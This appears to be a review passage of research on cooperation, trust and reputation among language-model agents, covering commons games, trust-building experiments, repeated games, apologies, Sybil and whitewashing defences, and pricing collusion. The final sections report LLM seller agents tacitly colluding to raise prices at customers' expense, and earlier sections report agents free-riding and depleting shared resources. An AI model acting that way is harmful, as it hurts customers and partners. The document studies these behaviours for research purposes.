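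Guo and colleagues tested eight models, first in teams of five copies of the same model. Almost every team did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first, because the agents had worked out some of the tools. For several models the gain then faded. In nearly every team, fewer agents came to do most of the cleaning. This seems to have been a sensible division of labour for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, whose teams' cleaning and scores stayed high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

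The agents' notes help explain the decline. One GPT-6-Sol agent ate 44 apples in a trial without cleaning anything, up from 12 in the trial before. A GPT-6-Luna agent cleared 49 cells and ate none. Agents see only their own apples, so they can easily credit a high score to harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made it possible.

In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard before the trial ended. Most did so early, even though their instructions said that a patch eaten bare would never recover. Eating the last apples just before the end would be reasonable, since the agents know how long a trial lasts. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard going much longer than most by waiting for apples to regrow. It did best in the second trial, after which the orchard died sooner again. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because the other agents,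 which were copies of the same model, would take any apples they left.

Knowing the hidden payoffs was not enough to do well, as the results for OpenHarvest show.

| Model | Payoffs known after five trials | Apples eaten at their most valuable stage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
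| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

Waiting for an apple to reach its most valuable stage is risky if someone else may eat it first, so low scores could reflect distrust as well as poor planning. Each model played each game under only three sets of hidden rules, so small differences between models mean little.

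### One cooperator among four others

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped limiting its harvest. The orchard died as quickly as it had with the other models' teams, and Claude's score fell to their level.

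The difference makes sense because other agents can benefit from a clean river but can't easily undo the cleaning, whereas any agent can take the apples that others leave on a tree.

Claude's cleaning was less clearly a sacrifice. Guo and colleagues also ran teams in which they told some agents to care about the group and others only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a team of five defectors, because there are no apples without cleaning. This resembles the snowdrift game, where an agent would rather do the work alone than have nobody do it. So a self-interested agent might also have kept cleaning if it expected the others not to. In OpenHarvest, an agent earned more by defecting, no matter how many others cooperated.

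OpenSocialJax tests how agents cope with unfamiliar rules and with partners whose behaviour changes. The rules stay fixed for all five trials, so it does not test whether agents notice when the rules change.

### When the conditions change

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes from one game to the next. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so meeting the target is better for the group only if p is above one half.

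Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk. At a risk of p = 0.1, this left them with 20, when they could have expected 36 by paying nothing. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. Several models correctly identified which choice had the higher expected payoff but hardly changed what they paid. No model consistently chose the most profitable response to partners with fixed behaviour.

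This kind of cooperation would survive a change in the stakes, but only because the agents hardly respond to them. It was fragile in other ways. In mixed groups where the other agents had contributed exactly their share, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make the group miss the target. An agent that contributes less than the rest of its group also always earns more than they do. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of one group whose members copy whoever earns more, the model that contributed least took over and the group succeeded less often. In larger populations with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk.

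*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) has five language-model agents share a GovSim fishery for up to 12 rounds. In two of the three versions, the lake's capacity shrinks during the game. The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, or 35 for the group, and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. The table shows the results for agents that could talk but could not make binding rules, with 40 runs of each version across eight models.

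| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Runs completed with nobody starving | Average number of agents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0% | 0.45 |

The shrinking lake in the middle row could supply exactly the 35 fish a round that the group needed over the whole game, provided the agents saved some of the early surplus. Almost no group managed this. However, the shrinking lake left no margin for error, whereas the steady one could supply 15 fish a round more than the group needed. The failures could therefore come from the change in capacity, the lack of margin, or both. Testing a lake with a constant capacity of 70, which would also supply exactly 35 fish a round, would help to separate the two explanations.

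## How do language-model agents build, lose and regain trust?

The fishery and orchard experiments measure how much a group takes from a shared stock, which does not show whether any agent relies on another. An agent that leaves apples on a tree may trust its neighbours or may not know that the apples are ripe. Chen measures trust more directly by charging agents to check a teammate's work and counting how often they pay.

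### The escape-room game

Chen's game puts four agents, A to D, in a locked room with a four-part password. Each agent can solve the puzzle for one part. For the other three parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent does one of three things:

- It checks a teammate, by paying one of its four coins to see that teammate's puzzle and solve it.
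- It volunteers a password.
- It passes.

If an agent volunteers the correct password, every agent still alive escapes. If the password is wrong, the agent that volunteered it dies. If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. An agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has not spent, and the rest score zero.

Agents A, B and C run on the model under test. D follows a script that makes it right or wrong in games Chen chooses. Nobody tells the other agents about D's mistakes, so they have to infer them from a check that gives a different answer or from a volunteer's death.

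The models carry a running summary from one game to the next. Chen compares each model with a copy that has no summary and so starts every game with no record of D. The table gives the total number of checks A, B and C make per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | Fall | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
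| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was reliable. GPT-5.4-mini, which checked little to begin with, cut it by less than one check per game. Chen's main table lists this drop as statistically significant, but the appendix does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost as often as it would have with unfamiliar teammates.

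The summary also tells the agents how earlier games went and how A, B and C behaved, so part of the fall could come from familiarity with the game. Chen answers that the amount of checking depends on D's record, and for most of the models it does. Sonnet is an exception in the last column, where it checked as often after D's early mistake as when D was never wrong, so that comparison gives no sign that D's record affected its checking.

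### What one failure does

After D's mistake in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked D more often than they did when it made no mistakes, but less than half as often as their copies without memory did. D's ten good games therefore still reduced their checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as it would among strangers, so the good games did not reduce its checking.

A mistake in the first game can only delay trust, because no trust exists yet. Chen therefore also had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in the fourth and fifth. In the games where D was right, Opus now averaged 2.51 checks instead of 1.33, and Sonnet averaged 2.87 instead of 2.20.

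The models also differed in whom they checked. After the single early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. For the two Claude models, D's share stayed at about a quarter. Multiplying each model's share by its total number of checks shows that GPT-5.1 and Opus both checked D about once every two games. But Opus also made 1.6 checks per game on teammates who had done nothing wrong, compared with 0.6 for GPT-5.1.

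A buyer who receives one bad batch also has to choose between testing only that supplier's parts and testing every supplier's. Testing them all makes sense if the fault might have a shared cause, such as a bad shipment of steel. In Chen's game, a conflict between answers points to a problem with one puzzle, so most of Opus's extra checks were probably wasted.

### Why clustered failures hurt longer

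The Claude models did single out D when it failed twice in a row at the start. The table gives the number of checks per game, then the share of those checks aimed at D, for games where D was right.

| Games in which D failed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 (12%) | 2.20 (24%) |
| 1 | 2.11 (25%) | 2.19 (25%) |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 (53%) | 2.13 (57%) |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 (37%) | 2.11 (24%) |
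| 4 and 5 | 2.51 (27%) | 2.87 (39%) |

Two failures in the first two games drew much more attention to D than failures in games 1 and 5, even though the game 5 failure was more recent. By contrast, a beta reputation score without forgetting would rate D the same under both schedules from the sixth game on, and one with forgetting would rate D lower under the second schedule.

Chen attributes this to the agents remembering D's record as a short story. Two failures in a row suggest a simple story, that D is unreliable, while two separate failures look like accidents. This explanation fits how the agents store their past, as written summaries that keep conclusions but leave out counts.

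Clustering D's failures early changed where the Claude models aimed their checks but hardly changed how many they made. When the two failures came together in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D than it did after scattered failures, perhaps because three good games had made a better first impression. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, aimed more of their checks at D in the last three games if it had failed after a good start than if it had failed right away.

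### Why constant checking cost lives

Checking uses up an agent's turn as well as a coin. If everyone checks in the same round, nobody volunteers and someone dies. In the games with an unreliable D, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and only 44% of its agents survived. Nobody had volunteered in 99% of the cases where one of its agents died. GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks per game and 84% of its agents survived.

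Chen concludes that compulsory checking is not a safety policy. That seems right wherever delay is dangerous, but the rules of this game make delay unusually dangerous. Flash is also an older and smaller model, so its endless checking could be a result of indecision as much as a cause of it. Trust is also not the only way to avoid endless checking. GPT-5.4-mini seldom checks even strangers, so with a reliable D it earned 3.44 coins per agent, more than either Claude model. It fell behind both once D began to fail.

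The samples are small, with ten runs for each schedule of failures and five for the reliable D. A more basic limit is that D gains nothing from a wrong answer, since all four agents share the goal of getting out. D's script also does not change when others check its answers. Chen's measure therefore captures trust in a teammate's competence much more than trust in its motives.

### The memory curse

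For agents that do gain by defecting, a longer record can make things worse. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. They tested seven open models, which anyone can download, on four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma (a game of competing claims), and a version of the Trust Game in which both players move at once. The agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds.

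Cooperation should be easy in this prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are those of a donation game in which b is twice c, plus a fixed sum for every player. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent should try cooperating if it thinks the chance that its partner plays grim trigger is above about 1%.

Yet in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92% of rounds when it could see two past rounds, 36% when it could see five, and 21% when it could see eighty. But with no visible history, most models mostly defected, as one would expect of agents that cannot reward or punish anyone.

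The 18 cases differ widely. One is Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the Trust Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one round.

Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that agents with a long record keep seeing both for many rounds, which prompts more defection and retaliation. A two-round record drops these events almost at once, much like a very low forgetting factor. The agents' written reasoning offers some support for this explanation. As the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B used words about cooperation 57% less often, but words about betrayal and risk only slightly less often. However, an agent stuck in mutual defection has little cooperation to write about, so the change in vocabulary could be a result of the collapse in cooperation rather than a sign of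 what caused it.

### Testing the explanation

Liu and colleagues ran several experiments to separate possible causes. In the first, they kept 80 rounds of Trust Game history on display but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and recovered less when they left more real rounds in place. The models' cooperation therefore depended on how much defection the history contained, not simply on its length.

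Next, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about future rounds, all from the public goods game. The table shows how often it cooperated with 80 rounds in view.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
| Trust Game | 35% | 100% |

The improvement carried over to three games that were not in the training data. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned either to look ahead or to cooperate whatever happens. Its partners were copies of itself, so these tests can't distinguish the two. A few hundred rounds against a partner that always defects would show which it learned.

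Removing written reasoning had mixed effects on cooperation. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of Trust Game rounds when it had to reason in writing before each move, and in all of them when it gave only its move. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a model list old grievances. However, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the Trust Game collapsed either way, to 7% with reasoning and 2% without. Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public goods game in 53% of rounds with reasoning and never without it.

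Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B never contributed when it could see two or five rounds, but contributed in 79% of rounds when it could see three. Several other models have similar jumps at three rounds, to values close to those they reached with reasoning, which might point to a mix-up in the data.

A final experiment paired a Trust Game agent that remembered two rounds with one that remembered eighty. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated in 32% of rounds and its partner in 4%. Forgetting made the first agent more willing to try cooperating again, but its partner seldom reciprocated, so it usually lost out when it tried.

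### Do frontier models forgive?

Liu and colleagues tested no frontier models. Among the models they did test, being larger gave no clear protection, since GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 4% in the public goods game. The evidence on the strongest commercial models comes from much shorter games.

The best-known result concerns GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired it with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated after that one defection. The result was the same when they reworded the instructions, renamed the options and changed the currency.

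GPT-4's behaviour looks like a grudge, but defecting also scored more points, because the game had a known end and this partner would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance exactly how the partner would play, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. But it did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round, so it does not seem to have been reasoning backwards from the last round.

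GPT-4 started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player could make mistakes. People responded similarly in noisy laboratory games run by Fudenberg and colleagues.

Newer models can be just as strict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and about 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. The second figure probably understates how readily the model would forgive a single defection, because some of those partners always defected and refusing to forgive them is sensible.

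In Chen's game, the same model gave a teammate a good deal of credit after one wrong answer, so it may respond differently to errors than to exploitation. The comparison only suggests this, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Affonso's games lasted between five and twenty rounds, too few to build up a long record, so we still don't know whether the memory curse affects frontier models. Strict retaliation contributes to the curse, but two copies of an agent that retaliates strictly and never defects first can cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake.

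Affonso also found two ways in which a good record can mislead. First, an agent can cooperate until the last round and then defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none of them in the tenth and last, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Second, a new version of a model can behave quite differently from the old one, so a supplier's record can become unreliable after a software update that the buyer doesn't know about. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 39% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% with GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8% to 57% over several versions of Google's Flash models.

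### Repair by action and by message

An agent that has defected can try to win its partner back by cooperating at its own expense. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives a small example, using payoffs that work like those of two firms choosing how much to produce. Together the agents earn most if each produces 3.75, and they end up at 5 each if they compete. The experimenters made one agent jump to 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat, and its partner answered with 5. They then made the first agent cut back to 2.5, well below its fair share, and the partner returned to 3.75 at once. One staged episode is weak evidence, but the first agent gave up some of its own payoff by cutting back, which a promise to cooperate would not have required.

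Messages can also help restore cooperation, at least when partners sometimes defect by accident. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation after 9% of mutual defections without messages, and after a higher but still only 22% with them. The proposed explanation is that these agents' messages gave real information about their next moves, so a partner could tell an accidental defection from an attempt to exploit it.

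Talk also matched behaviour in 15-round games between small open models and GPT-4.1 mini. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) reports more talk of friendship when players shared the money and more talk of money and vengeance when they stole it. But the small models were playing assigned characters, one of whom retaliates if betrayed, and these roles could explain both the words and the moves.

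### Do apologies predict cooperation?

The most detailed evidence on repairing trust comes from *From Apology to Action* (November 2026). Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues told two copies of the same model how an imaginary previous round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. Each then saw what the other had written and made one more move.

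GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Mistral Large 3 apologised at least as often after being cheated as after cheating its partner. After a one-sided defection, Claude Opus 4.8 apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the round before, and 23% of the time if only it had.

The next table shows how often each agent cooperated after one of them had defected alone and apologised.

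| Model | The agent that apologised | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a reliable sign that the agent would cooperate, but its partner often refused to risk cooperating. Claude cooperated more often when it apologised than when it didn't (73% against 41%). Mistral's apologies were unreliable. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't. The reasons agents gave for their choices were no more reliable as a sign of cooperation. When an agent had defected alone and said it wanted to repair trust, 74% of Claude's pairs went on to cooperate, compared with 23% of Mistral's.

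When both agents had defected, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always returned to cooperation together, perhaps because trust is easier to restore when neither agent has gained at the other's expense.

### Apologies with compensation

In a second experiment, agents that apologised could also take over some of their partner's penalty points. Each model had 30 chances to do so after it had defected and its partner had not.

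| Model | Times it paid | Both cooperated after payment | Both cooperated after an apology without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 of 29 | too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 of 30 | no cases |

Gemini's results give the strongest hint that compensation makes an apology believable. Gemini cooperated after all 30 apologies, so the difference between apologies with and without compensation comes entirely from its partner, which cooperated every time it received compensation and usually defected when it didn't. But Gemini chose when to compensate, and may have done so in situations where its partner would have cooperated anyway. Only an experiment that assigned compensation at random could settle this. Gemini also gave up less than it appears, because the experiment ended after the next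 move and the adjusted penalties never counted towards anything.

Claude's and Mistral's results point the other way, though bad faith may not be the reason. Some of their messages proposed that both agents choose the defecting option and called this cooperation. In one case, after mutual cooperation, Claude proposed this to lower both agents' penalties, but it would have raised them. All 13 of Claude's apologies in rounds where it had not defected were followed by mutual defection. An agent that has misread the payoffs can be sincere and still defect, so these figures partly measure how well the models understood the game.

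### How far the studies can be compared

| Study | Partner | Can the partner gain by cheating? | Length | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | A script that sometimes errs | No | 11 games in the tests with failures | Paid checks |
| Liu and colleagues | Copies of the same model | Yes | Up to 500 rounds, no announced end | Cooperation |
| Akata and colleagues | Other models, fixed strategies and people | Yes | 10 rounds, known end | Cooperation |
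| Affonso | Other models and fixed strategies | Yes | 5 to 20 rounds | Cooperation |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | A copy of the same model | Yes | One move after an invented past | Apologies, payments and next move |

Across the studies, the agents' behavior depended heavily on the past. Without a memory, Chen's models trusted nobody, and most of Liu and colleagues' models defected. Across the studies, a partner's lapse also damaged trust less when it had an innocent explanation, whether from the experimenter, as with GPT-4, or from the partner's own messages.

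Models differ widely in every study, even when they come from the same company. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems fairly consistent across the three studies that include it. After one wrong answer, it went back to checking as much as it does with strangers. It stopped cooperating in Affonso's last round, and in Ufeoshi and colleagues' second experiment it defected in 65% of cases after a partner had exploited it. GPT-5.5 defected in only 3% of such cases.

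Differences in design make further comparison difficult. Defection is the equilibrium in Akata and colleagues' game, so a model that never forgives is playing it well, while the same behaviour in Liu and colleagues' 500-round games forfeits nearly everything the agents could earn. Copies of one model may also come to cooperate more easily than different models would. A cooperation rate also can't substitute for Chen's measure of trust. A study could connect the two lines of work by keeping Chen's game and its price for checking, but giving D a share of the coins of every teammate that dies.

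## Can cooperation survive agents that lie, collude or change identity?

Reputation restrains a self-interested agent because a bad record can lose it future business. The threat of losing business is weaker if the agent can drop its record or fake a better one, and it may not deter an adversarial agent at all. Adversarial agents can also mix good behavior with bad. For example, a supplier might deliver good parts for a year while posting false complaints about its rivals.

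| What the agent does | Assumption that fails | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a good record in order to betray it | Future business is worth more than cheating once | A deposit that a cheat forfeits |
| Makes false reports about others | Reports are true | Requiring proof of a purchase, and giving more weight to trusted reporters |
| Controls many identities (a Sybil attack) | Each name belongs to a separate party | Scores that start from agents already trusted, and names tied to verified owners |
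| Returns under a new name after cheating (whitewashing) | A record stays with the agent | Dues or fees for newcomers, or one name for life |

### Cashing in a good record

A supplier with a good record attracts larger orders, which give it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between honesty and cheating for agents that can abandon one identity and start again under another.

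Suppose a supplier handles orders worth 100 a month, keeps 5 as its fee and could disappear with the full 100. If γ is 0.9, staying honest is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so disappearing pays better. A deposit of 60 that the supplier forfeits if it cheats would reduce the gain from disappearing to 40, and the supplier would stay honest. But once its good record brings in orders worth 1,000 a month, staying honest is worth 500 and disappearing is worth 940 even after losing the deposit, so the deposit has to grow with the orders.

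Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest business less profitable, because the supplier cannot use the money elsewhere. If tying up 60 costs the small supplier 1% a month, honesty is worth 44, which is still more than cheating. At 2% a month, honesty is worth 38, and the supplier cheats despite the deposit. A saboteur might cheat anyway, since it can accept losing the deposit as a cost of the attack.

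### Why cheap names make newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a group must distrust its newcomers when players can change names freely. In their model, players meet a random partner each round and can see everything that partner has done under their current name. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

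If players cannot change their names, they can all sustain cooperation by punishing each cheat for one round. If they can change names freely, a player can defect, gain 1 in payoff and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The group could threaten to stop cooperating after any defection, but a single mistake or one malicious player would then end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. Suppose α is 0.1 and established players defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. In a large group where slips are rare, a newcomer's average payoff in its first round is then −0.05, compared with 1.06 for an established player.

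An established player that cheats gains 1. It has a 90% chance of still being in the group next round, when it will return as a newcomer and earn 1.11 less. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, which cancels the gain.

The dues are wasteful, however, because an established player who defects against a newcomer gains 1 while the newcomer loses 2, compared with mutual cooperation. The average payoff in the group falls from 1 to about 0.95, or to 0.89 if α is 0.2. Most of the newcomers who bear this loss have never cheated anyone.

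Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where players sometimes defect by mistake, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that treats newcomers worse than established players. An old name must be valuable enough, compared with a new one, to deter players from cheating and starting over, and treating newcomers worse creates that difference in value with the least waste. Doing so only after somebody has defected would hardly help, because in a large group somebody defects by mistake in almost every round.

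Newcomers face similar dues in real markets. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and that sellers may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods.

An entry fee can replace the dues, and unlike a deposit, it doesn't require an authority to decide who has cheated. But a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating may exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. With α at 0.1, that fee would cost a poor player the equivalent of about 111 points, while the player earns only about 10 during its whole time in the group.

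Friedman and Resnick also propose permanent names, which each person can obtain only once in each community. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity but signs the new name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Players can then judge one another by their records without learning who anyone is. They defect against anyone who uses an ordinary name, so nobody gains by avoiding a permanent one. This restores full cooperation apart from slips, as long as the intermediary can tell whether two applications come from the same person.

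### How EigenTrust weighs praise

A cheat can also invent satisfied customers. The EigenTrust algorithm makes this harder by giving more weight to reports from trusted agents. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users spread fake files. It computes a global score for every agent in three steps:

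1. Each agent counts its good dealings with each partner, subtracts the bad ones and replaces any negative total with zero.
2. It divides these totals by their sum. Its ratings then add up to 1, so it cannot gain influence by rating more often.
3. An agent's global score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's own global score.

The last step is circular, so the program starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle. Kamvar and Schlosser's *Method and system for reputation management in peer-to-peer networks* describes the result as the left principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratings.

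These steps alone would not stop a group of accomplices. Suppose A and B are honest, and one cheat uses two names, X and Y. A gives its whole rating to B. B gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to X, because X once sold B some good parts. X and Y give their whole ratings to each other. Each time the program repeats the calculation, some of B's score moves to X and none comes back, so X and Y end up with all of the score.

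EigenTrust therefore needs some agents that its designers trust in advance. In each repetition, these agents receive a fixed share a of the total score, whatever the ratings are. If c_ij is agent i's rating of agent j, t_i is agent i's current score and p_j is agent j's share of the advance trust, the new score of agent j is

(1 − a) × Σ c_ij t_i + a p_j,

where the sum runs over all the agents i. If a is 0.2 and A is the only agent trusted in advance, the scores settle at 0.47 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.15 for X and Y together.

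The cheat, X, can still gain by treating B well. If this earns X half of B's rating instead of a tenth, X and Y together hold 0.47 of the total score. Scores also depend on which agents are trusted in advance. According to a Greek course project, *Extended EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management*, these agents are the system's designers, and scores are less representative for agents who never deal with them.

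### Agreement among liars

Honest agents may also need to agree on what happened, or on what to do next, while dishonest agents give them conflicting information. Suppose a buyer tells two suppliers whether to ship today, and the plan works only if both do the same. A dishonest buyer tells supplier 1 to ship and supplier 2 to wait. When the suppliers tell each other what the buyer said, supplier 1 cannot know whether the buyer or supplier 2 is lying. If both trust the buyer, the plan fails because only supplier 1 ships.

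A third supplier solves the problem. Each supplier can compare the order it received with the orders the other two report receiving, and follow the majority. If only one of the four agents is lying, the honest suppliers will always do the same thing, and if the buyer is honest, they will do what it said.

In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved the general result that, without signatures, agents can be certain of reaching agreement only if more than two thirds of them are honest. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit if messages arrive on time, because supplier 1 can show supplier 2 the signed order and expose the buyer.

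"Honest" here means only that an agent follows the procedure. The result guarantees that honest agents will agree, but not that they will treat anyone well. Four suppliers could follow the procedure and use it to agree on an inflated price. The result also requires more than two-thirds of participants to be honest, so it offers no protection if one party can register enough names to make up a third of them.

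### When agents trust one another at everyone else's expense

Trust among sellers harms customers when the sellers' gains come at customers' expense. In the simulated market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers would each charge 1.33 if they competed and 2.05 if they acted as a monopoly. At the monopoly price, each seller's profit would rise from 0.08 to 0.20, but the share of customers who buy nothing would rise from 2% to 24%, so customers are better off if the sellers fail to cooperate. The sellers face a social dilemma, because one that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20.

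Pricing programs can learn to collude without communicating. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning came to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs too for a while, then returned to the high price.

Language models reach collusive prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, and under one version of the instructions profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, under another version that added that a lower price usually sells more.

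The agents set high prices partly because their plans emphasized avoiding price wars. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. They found similar results with GPT-5.2, a newer model.

Lee tested whether collusion survives when sellers use models from different companies. When all four sellers in a market used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost customers. Lee used each company's cheapest model, so stronger ones may behave differently.

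Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average, although a market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini started with the highest prices, and the Claude and DeepSeek sellers earned more by charging slightly less. A regulator that blamed whichever seller raised the price would miss the sellers that profited most.

### How fragile is algorithmic collusion?

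*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that other differences between sellers matter more. The sellers in the study used the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one using a larger model | 21% |
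| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

These results fit the theory of repeated games fairly well, because a short-sighted seller cares less about a future price war and a seller with little data cannot easily tell when its rival has cheated. The rise from two sellers to three is harder to explain. The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because Lee varied the model while Keppo and colleagues mainly varied patience, information and the number of sellers. When Keppo and colleagues gave one seller a larger model, prices barely changed.

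Critics question the earlier results with Q-learning. Programs that don't remember past prices can keep prices high even though they cannot punish a price cut. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) calls this "spurious" collusion. One cause is too little exploration, which can also make simple learners cooperate in the donation game. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) objects that the programs in the 2020 study needed the equivalent of dozens of years to learn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

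The objections about speed and use are weaker for language models, which need no special training to set prices. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

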